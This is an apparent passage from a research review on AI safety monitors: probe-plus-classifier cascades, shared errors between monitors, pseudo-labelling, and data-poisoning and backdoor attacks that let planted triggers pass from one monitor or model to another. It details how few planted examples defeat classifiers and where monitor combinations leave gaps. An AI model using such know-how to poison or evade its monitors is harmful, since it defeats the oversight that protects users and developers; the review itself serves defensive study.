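The F1 scores alone don't show whether the classifiers missed more harm, because false alarms also lower F1. Suppose a classifier catches 659 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in a test set and raises 341 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.659. Its F1 would fall to 0.585 if it lost coverage and caught only 554, with the same number of false alarms. It would also fall to 0.585 if the classifier still caught 659 but raised 594 false alarms, even though its coverage would be unchanged.

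Dinută and colleagues do not report a score on OpenAI's set for the classifier trained on all 77,013 labels. That score would help to separate the explanations. If it were also below 0.659, the pool itself would be the likely cause; if it were higher, mistakes in the pseudo-labels would be the leading explanation.

The results for responses were mixed as well. On XSTest, which tests whether classifiers can tell harmful material from harmless material that resembles it, five of the six versions with 2,000 labels scored below plain training. MultiMatch with rewriting scored 0.672, compared with 0.641 for plain training.

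All six versions beat plain training on WildGuard, so a developer who tested only on prompts from the pool would have had no warning of the problem, whatever its cause.

### A probe trained on a larger classifier's verdicts

Anthropic has published the fullest account of a probe and a language-model classifier used together on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The training exchanges were synthetic and already had hard labels, which the researchers replaced with soft labels from a larger classifier they had fine-tuned from Sonnet 4.

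Probes trained on the larger classifier's soft labels and on the original hard labels performed similarly, so the soft labels gave no visible benefit and the mistakes in them did no visible harm. Soft labels might matter more on production traffic, which has no original labels. Using more than about a quarter of the training data did not improve the probe.

Each label described a whole exchange, but the probe had to classify the exchange after every token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and ordinary training would push the probe to classify that passage as harmful too.

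The researchers dealt with this by weighting the loss at each token. They first averaged the probe's log-odds of harm over a window of 16 tokens. If *z*ₜ is the average at token *t*, the weight of that token is

exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens *s* in the exchange. A token with an average of −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a token with an average of 3. The harmful label therefore puts almost no pressure on passages that the probe already considers harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the probe's worst false alarm.

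The weights make training depend on the probe's current scores. If the probe gives low scores to an entire harmful exchange, the weights spread out over its tokens and the label still affects training. But if the probe gives high scores to one harmless passage in that exchange, the loss concentrates there and can train the probe to flag the wrong part.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, made by people whose exchanges were not in the classifiers' training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat another about a third of that size, although it flagged more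 harmless scientific requests.

### What the probe and the classifier gained from each other

The probe's scores correlated less strongly with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers used Spearman correlation, which compares how two classifiers rank the same attacks from least to most suspicious. The probe ranked attacks differently even though it had trained on the same exchanges as the other classifiers, with labels from another language model.

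That result is encouraging for distillation, which might have made the probe a copy of its teacher. But the published comparison is with the two smaller classifiers, not with the teacher. Two classifiers can also rank attacks differently overall and still miss the same ones, a question covered in "Measurements of the mistakes that monitors share".

The researchers then combined pairs of classifiers by averaging their log-odds:

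*z* = *α* *z*₁ + (1 − *α*) *z*₂.

The probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two language-model classifiers did together. Cunningham and colleagues chose *α* for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test set, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well.

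In the production version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a single language-model classifier on every exchange.

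In a separate test, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An earlier cascade of two language-model classifiers had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 1.7, so finding only one does not show that the new system is harder to break.

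In this design, labels pass only from the large classifier to the probe. Retraining the probe on the system's final verdicts would cause a further problem, because the probe supplies more than half of each verdict's weight and would be training partly on its own output.

### When one judge labels both the training and the test data

A more recent probe was trained entirely on model-made labels and appeared to beat a much larger text monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on the activations of Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. The training set contained more than a million labelled chunks of conversations between users and AI agents. Each chunk was a single request, action or explanation.

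A language-model judge produced the labels by working through a fixed sequence of questions about the company's cyber policy. Where an answer was uncertain, it moved to more specific questions or followed both branches. It labelled a chunk only if every branch led to the same verdict. This process is too slow for live monitoring, but the labels can be used to train the probe.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful test chunks at thresholds that flagged no more than 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to do the same job, caught 72.7%. However, the same judge labelled both the test chunks and the million examples used to train the probe, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per chunk. The test also left out every chunk that the judge could not decide how to label, and these probably include many of the hardest cases.

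The probe's advantage was less clear on outside data. In a test on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from CyberSecEval, a public benchmark, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones at the strictest threshold. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% but flagged only 0.13%. Over the whole range of false-alarm rates below 10%, all three text monitors in the comparison did better than the probe. Besides the difference in labels, the test used single requests, while the probe had trained on long conversations.

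Another outside test was more favourable. The security company Gray Swan had recorded successful attacks on Beam, using its own judge to decide which ones had worked. When Alfano and colleagues replayed them, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe had evidently learned more than the quirks of the judge used to train it. Still, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours, and the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

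Some developers use a model to correct existing labels. To train *Protect* (2025), a set of monitors for businesses, developers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain its verdict on each training example and propose a final label. They checked samples of the proposed changes by hand. Without such checks, a relabelling model could introduce its own systematic errors throughout the training set.

Tests with random label errors are not a good guide to this danger, because a judge's mistakes tend to be more systematic. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) studies monitors trained on labels that the researchers flipped independently at random, and argues that a monitor that gives its verdict in a single pass can tolerate such noise well.

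### Retraining a classifier on its own reasoned verdicts

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model on its own labels rather than those of a separate labeller. They used a Qwen3 language model that can either answer immediately or reason first. In each round, the model reasoned about every example in a dataset and labelled it. They then trained it to give those labels immediately, as a single token, and used the retrained model to label the data again.

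The classifier improved in each of five rounds, and its final performance was close to that of one trained on the true labels. This held for its immediate verdicts, its reasoned verdicts and the averages of several reasoned verdicts.

The method works because the model produces better labels when it reasons first than when it answers immediately. In effect, one model serves as two monitors, and the one that reasons uses more compute. Training the immediate verdicts also improved the reasoned ones, so the next round started with better labels. A mistake that the model makes both with and without reasoning would remain in every round.

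This result looks better than those of most models that train on their own answers. Such models often improve briefly and then decline through confirmation bias, and five rounds may have been too few to show a decline. Martin and Roger caution that they did not stress-test the method on harder, more realistic problems. They think it may help with monitors that developers already trust, but probably not with a model that might be holding back its abilities.

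### Two monitors over many rounds

None of these experiments had two safety monitors relabel data for each other over many rounds. MultiMatch's exchange of labels came closest, but it took place within one network. Martin and Roger repeated the labelling with only one model.

The most important unknown is how training on each other's labels would affect the differences between Anthropic's two monitors. The monitors seem to work well together because they score attacks differently, and Wang and Zhou's theory suggests that repeated labelling would reduce those differences. Rahman and Caragea designed their training weights partly to preserve such differences between ordinary text classifiers. No published experiment has applied this approach to safety monitors, or measured whether a pair could learn from each other's detections before their mistakes became too similar.

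## Measurements of the mistakes that monitors share

How much a second monitor adds depends on how far its misses overlap with the first one's, and researchers usually measure this overlap as a correlation. If one monitor misses a fraction *p*₁ of harmful exchanges, the other misses *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then the fraction that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

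In the running example, E misses 10% of harmful exchanges and C misses 20%, so the square root is 0.12. If *r* is 0, 2% of harmful exchanges get past both monitors; if *r* is 0.5, 8% do. Adding C to E therefore lowers the miss rate by 8 percentage points when *r* is 0 but by only 2 when *r* is 0.5, a loss of three-quarters of the benefit.

The correlation between these two monitors cannot rise above 0.67, which it reaches when C misses everything that E misses. Only monitors with equal miss rates can have a correlation of 1. A low correlation may therefore just mean that one monitor misses far more than the other.

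### When overlap helps

Overlap between two monitors' misses helps a cascade that blocks only what both flag. With E and C, the share of harmful exchanges missed falls from 28% at *r* = 0 to 22% at *r* = 0.5, though it can never fall below C's miss rate of 20%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves more generally that positively associated errors help a system that fails when any part fails and hurt one that fails only when every part fails.

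Developers can set a low threshold for C because its flags only trigger a second check. Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used two language models. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it forwarded about 10% of traffic to the second. If a lower threshold cut C's misses from 20% to 2%, the cascade would miss between 10% and 12% of harmful exchanges, whatever the correlation between C's misses and E's. The cascade would still miss everything that E misses, because E's verdict is final.

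Some designs give the cheap monitor more influence. Kramár and colleagues let their probe flag an exchange without consulting the language model, and McKenzie and colleagues averaged the two monitors' scores on the exchanges that their probe forwarded. In both designs C can make up for some of E's misses, so it again matters whether both monitors miss the same exchanges.

To catch everything that either monitor would flag, the developer has to send E the exchanges that C did not flag, which is nearly all traffic. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this design "screening" and warns against reporting its detection rate alongside the much lower cost of forwarding only flagged requests, since no single cascade achieves both.

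### Overlap between monitors of agent actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports one of the most direct measurements on safety monitors. Yang tested monitors that check an AI agent's actions, such as shell commands, before the agent carries them out. The test data included 560 actions that a monitor should block. One monitor was a set of 174 rules that match fixed patterns in an action's text. The others were language models prompted to act as judges.

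Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed more actions, 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, shared errors with the other judges about as much as they did with each other.

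The rules did worse outside the domain they were designed for, missing 53% of harmful actions involving cloud services and similar systems. On a collection of dangerous scripts from another research team, every monitor missed most cases, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between what would be expected if they were independent and the maximum possible. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the monitors.

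Yang did not test a probe. A probe works differently from a prompted judge but depends on a language model's activations, so it may share more mistakes with a judge than the rules do, and fewer than a second judge does. Cunningham's group found a relatively low correlation between the scores of their probe and those of a language-model classifier, but this does not measure how often both miss the same cases.

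### Why different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered about 14,000 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models that answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

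Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points in the smaller group of models and 7 in the larger. A shared base architecture, which the researchers could check only in the larger group, added 8 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models did, by 13.5 points in the smaller group and 5 in the larger.

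This measure does not apply directly to monitors, because a monitor has only two possible verdicts, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. But the results show that models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, which makes it risky to assume that their errors are independent.

Kim's group also found that a model overrated less accurate models when grading them, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. A developer who uses the expensive monitor to grade the cheap one could expect a similar bias.

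The link between accuracy and overlap also appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better. On a general test set, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the three larger models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones (71% and 65%), but their errors were still more correlated (0.60 and 0.29).

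Choosing a second monitor from another company may not do much to reduce shared mistakes. Across the six frontier models that Hossain's group tested, errors were about as correlated between companies as between Google's own models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) similarly found that when 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, their errors were not noticeably more correlated within model families than across them. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap.

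Monitors may also share errors because they follow the same written policy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases in which a cheap model that scores text against written criteria had made a confident error. The language models repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, when about 121 repeats were expected. The paper suggests that the written criterion clearly pointed to one answer in these cases but the label was different, so every model that read the criterion made the same error. If two monitors shared errors in this way, a confidence filter would keep many of the resulting pseudo-labels.

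### How CAPA measures similarity

An error correlation uses only whether each verdict was right or wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure called CAPA that also uses the models' probabilities, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. For each question, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities. The average of these sums over all questions is the observed agreement, *A*.

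Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach. With two options, this is

*A*₀ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer. With more options, the second term is smaller, because two wrong answers may differ. CAPA is then

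(*A* − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean that their mistakes are more alike. If E and C give plain verdicts on the balanced pool, *A*₀ is 0.74. With a shared error of 8%, they agree on 86% of examples, and CAPA is (0.86 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.46. Using probabilities instead of plain verdicts makes a difference when both monitors are unsure. If one monitor puts the chance that an exchange is harmful at 49% and the other at 51%, this is complete disagreement under plain verdicts but half agreement under CAPA with probabilities.

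Goel's group used CAPA to compare 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty did not appear to explain much of this trend.

### Different knowledge or a weaker model

Goel and colleagues also tested whether a student model learns more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. They trained students with 7–9 billion parameters on labels from teachers with 1–3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Students improved more when the two models were less similar before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. That difference therefore explained much of the original relationship, but differences in knowledge still seemed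 to matter.

Goel's group also trained the same student models on correct labels to see where the improvement came from. On test questions that this comparison model got right and the teacher got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 72% of the time, so it must have used its own knowledge. On questions that the teacher got right and the comparison model got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, which Goel's group attribute to knowledge it gained from the teacher.

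The overall accuracies imply that the teacher alone was right on about 3% of questions, and the comparison model alone on about 10%. The student's own knowledge therefore probably accounted for more of the improvement than the teacher's did. The 3% still matters for a pair of monitors because the stronger model would make these mistakes even after training on correct labels.

Two models can also disagree because one is weak. Suppose a developer replaces C with a worse monitor that is wrong on 40% of the pool, with errors still independent of E's. The new monitor disagrees with E on 42% of examples, compared with 26% for C, but it is right in only 6 of every 42 disagreements, compared with 8 of every 26. CAPA is 0 for both pairs, so it does not show which monitor would be the better teacher. Wang and Zhou's disagreement condition accounts for weakness by raising the threshold from 25% for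 C to 45% for the new monitor, whose 42% disagreement with E is too low to pass.

Something similar may explain the most independent pairs that Hossain and colleagues found. On the general test set, the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of 0.07. But their average error rates were 11% and 34%, so the small model was right on about 56% of the frontier model's mistakes, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the two disagreed, the small model was right roughly one time in six, which would make it a poor source of labels for the frontier model.

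Weak judges can still be useful in a vote. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a majority vote of six frontier and five open-weight models was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the six frontier models alone. On the general test set, the mixed group did slightly worse than the three most accurate frontier models.

### Shared errors and shared difficulty

Two monitors may miss the same exchanges because those exchanges are hard. Suppose half of all harmful exchanges are easy, and both monitors catch all of them. Of the hard half, E misses 20% and C misses 40%, which are 10% and 20% of all harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent within the hard half, both miss 8% of it, or 4% of all harmful exchanges. That is twice the 2% that independence across the whole set would predict, although neither monitor's mistakes have influenced the other's.

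The cause of the monitors' shared mistakes affects what training can achieve, but not how many exchanges currently get past both monitors. The monitors' correct labels on similar exchanges can expose a mistake that both make more or less by chance, but not one that comes from a wrong rule both have learned.

Estimates vary widely on how much of the shared error is explained by the difficulty of the questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than Kohli predicted for independent judges. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each question, explained only 7% of this shortfall.

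Hossain's group measured difficulty by the small models' errors, and adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between frontier models. In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the extra joint misses by language-model judges. The share depended on which other monitors Yang used to measure difficulty and on whether a referral to a human counted as a miss.

Both ways of measuring difficulty, by human disagreement and by other models' errors, have weaknesses. How much people disagree about a question may not match how hard it is for models. Other models' errors can include the mistake under study, so if every model has learned the same false rule, the cases that rule affects will all look difficult.

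### Three meanings of "failing together"

An attacker complicates these measurements, because a prompt that gets past one safeguard may not get past another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three questions about safeguards that fail together:

- Can an attacker obtain the same harmful behaviour past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
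- Do both safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker get past the whole system?

Researchers placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model with weak safety training. These included two linear probes and a guard model (a classifier with 8 billion parameters). The researchers then ran an automated search for prompts that would produce each of 100 harmful behaviours.

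When the search attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between most pairs of safeguards were no higher than the average correlation between repeated runs with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search three times against Vicuna without a safeguard, and the results had an average correlation of 0.62. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, while the correlations between the repeated runs varied by 0.094.

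Some behaviours were easier than others to obtain from Vicuna. Adjusting for this removed 71% of the average correlation across the 15 pairs on Vicuna, but only 34% on Llama-2, which had stronger safety training. The safeguards were not independent, but the experiment could not show that their particular combination caused the overlap.

The formula for joint misses applies to the second question, in which both safeguards see the same prompt. Four of the seven safeguards blocked at most 30 of 800 prompts each. Their failures were almost perfectly correlated because they blocked so few prompts. Without the results for the unprotected model, this correlation could have looked like evidence of a shared blind spot.

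A low correlation could be just as misleading. The guard model and the better of the two probes are the closest match in this experiment to an expensive monitor and a cheap one. In the separate attacks, their correlation was only 0.06, but it could not have exceeded about 0.11 because the guard model let through about 3% of attacks and the probe 73%. The probe added almost nothing to the guard model, even though it had blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests before the search began to adapt to it.

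The whole system did worse than the separate tests predicted. With the guard model removed, attacks on the other six safeguards together succeeded 57% of the time, while 47% of attempts had succeeded against all six separately. Similarly, attacks on a system of just the two probes succeeded 75% of the time, while 67% had succeeded against both separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs as systems, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone.

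There was also a gap on a set of harmless prompts. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the full system refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. Monitors that only read an exchange should not interact in this way.

These results also depend on the attack method. Attacks found by a different search method, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts, got past the guard model 19% of the time instead of 3%. A developer could therefore find that monitors share few mistakes under one kind of attack and many more under another.

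### Whether training makes mistakes more alike

None of these studies shows that mutual training causes monitors to share mistakes. They measure overlap between existing models and safeguards, which the researchers had not trained on each other's labels. Goel's group did train students on teachers' labels, but they caution that they found only a correlation. To test causation, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

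In a small controlled test, Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open-weight models as judges, each with two kinds of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. This suggests that such training does not by itself explain why frontier models share so many errors, but these judges did not learn from one another's verdicts.

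The correlation between two monitors' errors can also rise after mutual training even if the pair misses no more harmful exchanges than before. Suppose that E misses 10% of harmful exchanges and C misses 20%, and that their errors are independent, so 2% get past both. If training on E's labels cuts C's miss rate to 5% only by teaching C to catch exchanges that E already caught, the same 2% still get past both, but the correlation rises from 0 to 0.23.

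Yang observed this effect when adding cloud-security rules to the rule-based monitor. The new rules cut its miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, and its errors on actions involving cloud services became more correlated with those of all four judges. But the number of those actions that both the rules and each judge missed did not change, and the new rules caught no action that any three judges had all missed.

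## Experiments on poisoned training data

Monitors can come to share mistakes by accident or because an attacker planted examples in their training data. Researchers do not appear to have tested such an attack on two safety monitors that label data for each other. They have poisoned image classifiers, chatbots and single safety classifiers, and these experiments show how little planted data an attacker needs and when one corrupted model passes its faults to another.

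### What an attacker can change

An attacker can poison the labels in a training set, for instance by bribing an annotator to enter wrong ones. An attacker can also poison the unlabelled data, which only requires getting examples into a collection that the developer will label later. If a monitor learns from live traffic, anyone with an account can do this by sending requests.

Poisoned training examples can be correctly labelled. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call an attack "clean label" if a human labeller would agree with the label on every planted example. Such an attack works through what the model learns to associate with the labels, so a person who audits them may find nothing to correct.

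*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes attacks that aim to undermine a model's general performance from attacks that aim to cause specific behaviour on a subset of inputs. Attackers have tried the first kind on spam filters, but such broad damage is hard for a developer to overlook. A targeted attack may change the model's verdict on just one chosen example. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a particular feature, called the trigger, while it behaves normally on other inputs.

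Backdoors are hard to notice in ordinary statistics, because a few dozen extra misses in a million exchanges barely change overall accuracy. On a test set without the trigger, accuracy would not fall at all.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoned examples making up 1% of a safety classifier's training set caused very high error rates on inputs the attacker had chosen.

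### Why pseudo-labels help the attacker

When people label the training data, an attacker who plants a harmful request needs someone to mistake it for a harmless one. Pseudo-labels are the model's own guesses, so the model can mislabel the request without any human error. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) identifies this as the weak point, because an attacker who can influence the guesses can influence the labels the model trains on.

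Semi-supervised methods learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones by spreading labels from the labelled examples to similar unlabelled ones. An attacker who controls some of the unlabelled examples can cause labels to spread to examples they don't fit. Once the model is confident in a wrong label, it treats that label like one from a person, and the mistake grows as an accidental one would. Having people check every example would prevent this, but then the developer would save no labelling effort.

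### How little planted data was enough

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) describes the first attack on semi-supervised learning that poisons only the unlabelled data. In each trial, Carlini picked a test image and a wrong label at random, planted examples in the unlabelled data and trained a classifier. The attack succeeded if the classifier gave the image that label.

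Across three image datasets and three leading training methods, attacks succeeded in 67% of trials when planted examples made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Comparable attacks on labelled data had needed to change 1% of the training set. The classifiers stayed as accurate as before on other images.

Poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means poisoning about 50 images. In a pool of a million exchanges, the same share is 1,000 exchanges, which equals the total number of genuine harmful exchanges in the running example. An attacker could send that many automatically.

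For these attacks, Carlini assumed that the attacker knew at least one of the labelled images. When the attacker knew none of them and planted examples made up 1% of the data, about half of the attacks produced the label the attacker chose. The rest made the classifier mislabel the image, usually as a third class. A monitor has only two labels, so any wrong label is the one the attacker wants.

More accurate training methods were easier to poison. Attacks on the three leading methods usually succeeded, while attacks on four older methods, which reached only about 60% accuracy, rarely did. When Carlini made the leading methods less accurate by using a smaller network and less training, attacks succeeded less often. Carlini attributes this to better methods extracting more information from unlabelled data, which would include whatever an attacker has planted there. One of the most vulnerable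 methods was FixMatch, which Dinută and colleagues later used to train a classifier of harmful prompts.

Carlini also developed a defence based on how predictions change during training. An ordinary image's prediction tends to depend on many other images, while planted images mostly influence one another. Carlini recorded every prediction after each pass through the data and used these records to separate the planted images from the rest perfectly in every task. Even when an attack had failed, the method found all the planted images, but it wrongly removed 0.1% of the ordinary ones.

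The defence roughly doubles training time, because the developer has to train once to find the planted examples and again without them. Carlini expects future attacks to get around it. The defence might also raise more false alarms on live traffic, because the ordinary images it came closest to rejecting were near-duplicates, and users often copy prompts from one another.

### What has changed since 2021

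Later attacks affected many more inputs. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) found that five existing backdoor attacks failed against semi-supervised methods, then designed one for this setting. Poisoning 0.2% of the training data made most of the classifiers they tested misclassify over 80% of images that contained the trigger. Their attacker knew neither the labelled data nor the network's design. Five existing defences did not stop the attack.

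Defences designed for semi-supervised learning have since done much better. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reduced the average success rate of several backdoor attacks from 84.7% to 1.8% without making the classifier less accurate on clean data. Its method partly relies on smoothing images, which has no obvious equivalent for text.

### How corruption could pass from one monitor to the other

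The effect of poisoning on a pair of monitors has to be inferred from how the training works. Suppose that the cheap monitor C has a backdoor and labels every exchange containing the trigger as harmless. The expensive monitor E has no backdoor and misses the usual 10% of harmful exchanges. An attacker sends 1,000 harmful exchanges that contain the trigger.

**If both monitors read the same content**, E can learn the backdoor from C's labels. All 1,000 exchanges enter E's training data labeled as harmless, and E can detect what they have in common. E also labels the exchanges for C, and 900 of those 1,000 labels are correct. In a single round of mutual training, C could therefore lose the backdoor while E acquires it. The final result would depend on how much weight each monitor gives the other's labels and how many trusted examples contain the trigger.

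If the trigger never appears in the pool, C won't pass on this mistake, at least not through wrong labels. But when the pool comes from live traffic, the attacker can make sure the trigger appears in it.

**If their views differ**, E may be unable to detect the trigger. E then cannot distinguish the planted exchanges from other harmful ones, and their wrong labels act like random noise. C already mislabels 200 of the 1,000 ordinary harmful exchanges. With 200 planted exchanges, it would mislabel 400 out of 1,200, and E could still learn from the correct majority. With 1,000 planted exchanges, it would mislabel 1,200 out of 2,000, and E might start to miss harmful exchanges of every kind. The developer would be more likely to notice this broad damage than a backdoor.

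If C is a probe and E reads the text that produced the activations C reads, any trigger that affects C must be present in that text in some form. It is uncertain how easily E could learn to recognise the trigger.

If the developer keeps only labels on which C and E agree, the filter removes the 900 exchanges that E flags, because C labels them harmless. It keeps the 100 that E misses, because both monitors wrongly label them harmless. E therefore trains on its 100 mistakes and none of its 900 correct labels. If this raised E's miss rate on such exchanges to 30%, the next batch of 1,000 would add 300 wrong labels. The developer would have done better to use E's labels without the filter, since 90% of them were correct.

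The filter works better if E catches every exchange that contains the trigger, because the filter then removes them all from the training data and E stays clean. But C keeps its backdoor, because it never receives the labels that could correct it.

### Tests on teachers and students

Experiments on distillation support part of this reasoning. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), the teacher was clean, but the attacker could plant images in the student's training data. When the student learned only from the planted labels, an ordinary backdoor worked on over 80% of triggered images. When it learned only from the teacher's outputs, the success rate fell to almost zero, because the trigger did not affect the teacher, which labeled the planted images correctly.

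The protection disappeared when the attacker planted images that the clean teacher itself mislabelled. On two of the datasets, the success rate stayed above about 70%, regardless of how much weight training gave to the teacher's outputs. On a third, at least 90% of attacks succeeded even when the student learned only from the teacher, including when the two networks had different designs. Making the student smaller didn't help either. About 75% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker replaced 1% of the training set, which was a tenth of the images in one of the ten classes.

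This matches the inference that a clean monitor used as a labeller blocks mistakes it does not make itself, but passes on those an attacker can induce. The experiments used images and one fixed trigger, so they do not show how often this would happen with text.

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which the teacher has a backdoor and the training data is clean. The teachers were six language models with existing backdoors, and they gave harmful answers to 10–93% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' outputs gave harmful answers to less than 6% of such requests. The triggers were rare in the training data, so the students received almost no information about them.

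The researchers then built backdoors designed to survive distillation, and these worked on student models up to about 60% of the time. The backdoors transferred more strongly when more of the training data contained parts of the trigger.

Backdoors could also pass between model families, but not for every behaviour tested. After distillation from a Llama 2 teacher, a Mistral student switched to French in 68.6% of cases when the trigger was present and 3.3% when it was absent. The student also became less safe in general, giving harmful answers to about 21% of harmful requests with or without the trigger.

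The student models in these experiments learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A monitor's soft label is a single number and conveys far less, so a backdoor might be less likely to spread through labels on ordinary traffic. But if the traffic contains the trigger, one wrong label per exchange could be enough to spread the backdoor.

### Hidden traits and shared base models

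Corruption can sometimes pass through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a language model prompted to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, continued number sequences, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait.

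Traits passed more readily between models that shared a base model. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's group found that a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński's group saw the same pattern when they trained a Qwen model to count letters and used it as a teacher. Another copy of its base model, trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, improved at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as a control at 9.3%, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

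Part of a backdoor also passed from teacher models to student models through number sequences. With the trigger, the teachers showed the chosen behaviour on 95.5% of prompts and the students on 23.5%, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. Neither group showed it without the trigger. These students had learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that saw only the numbers needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0% at best.

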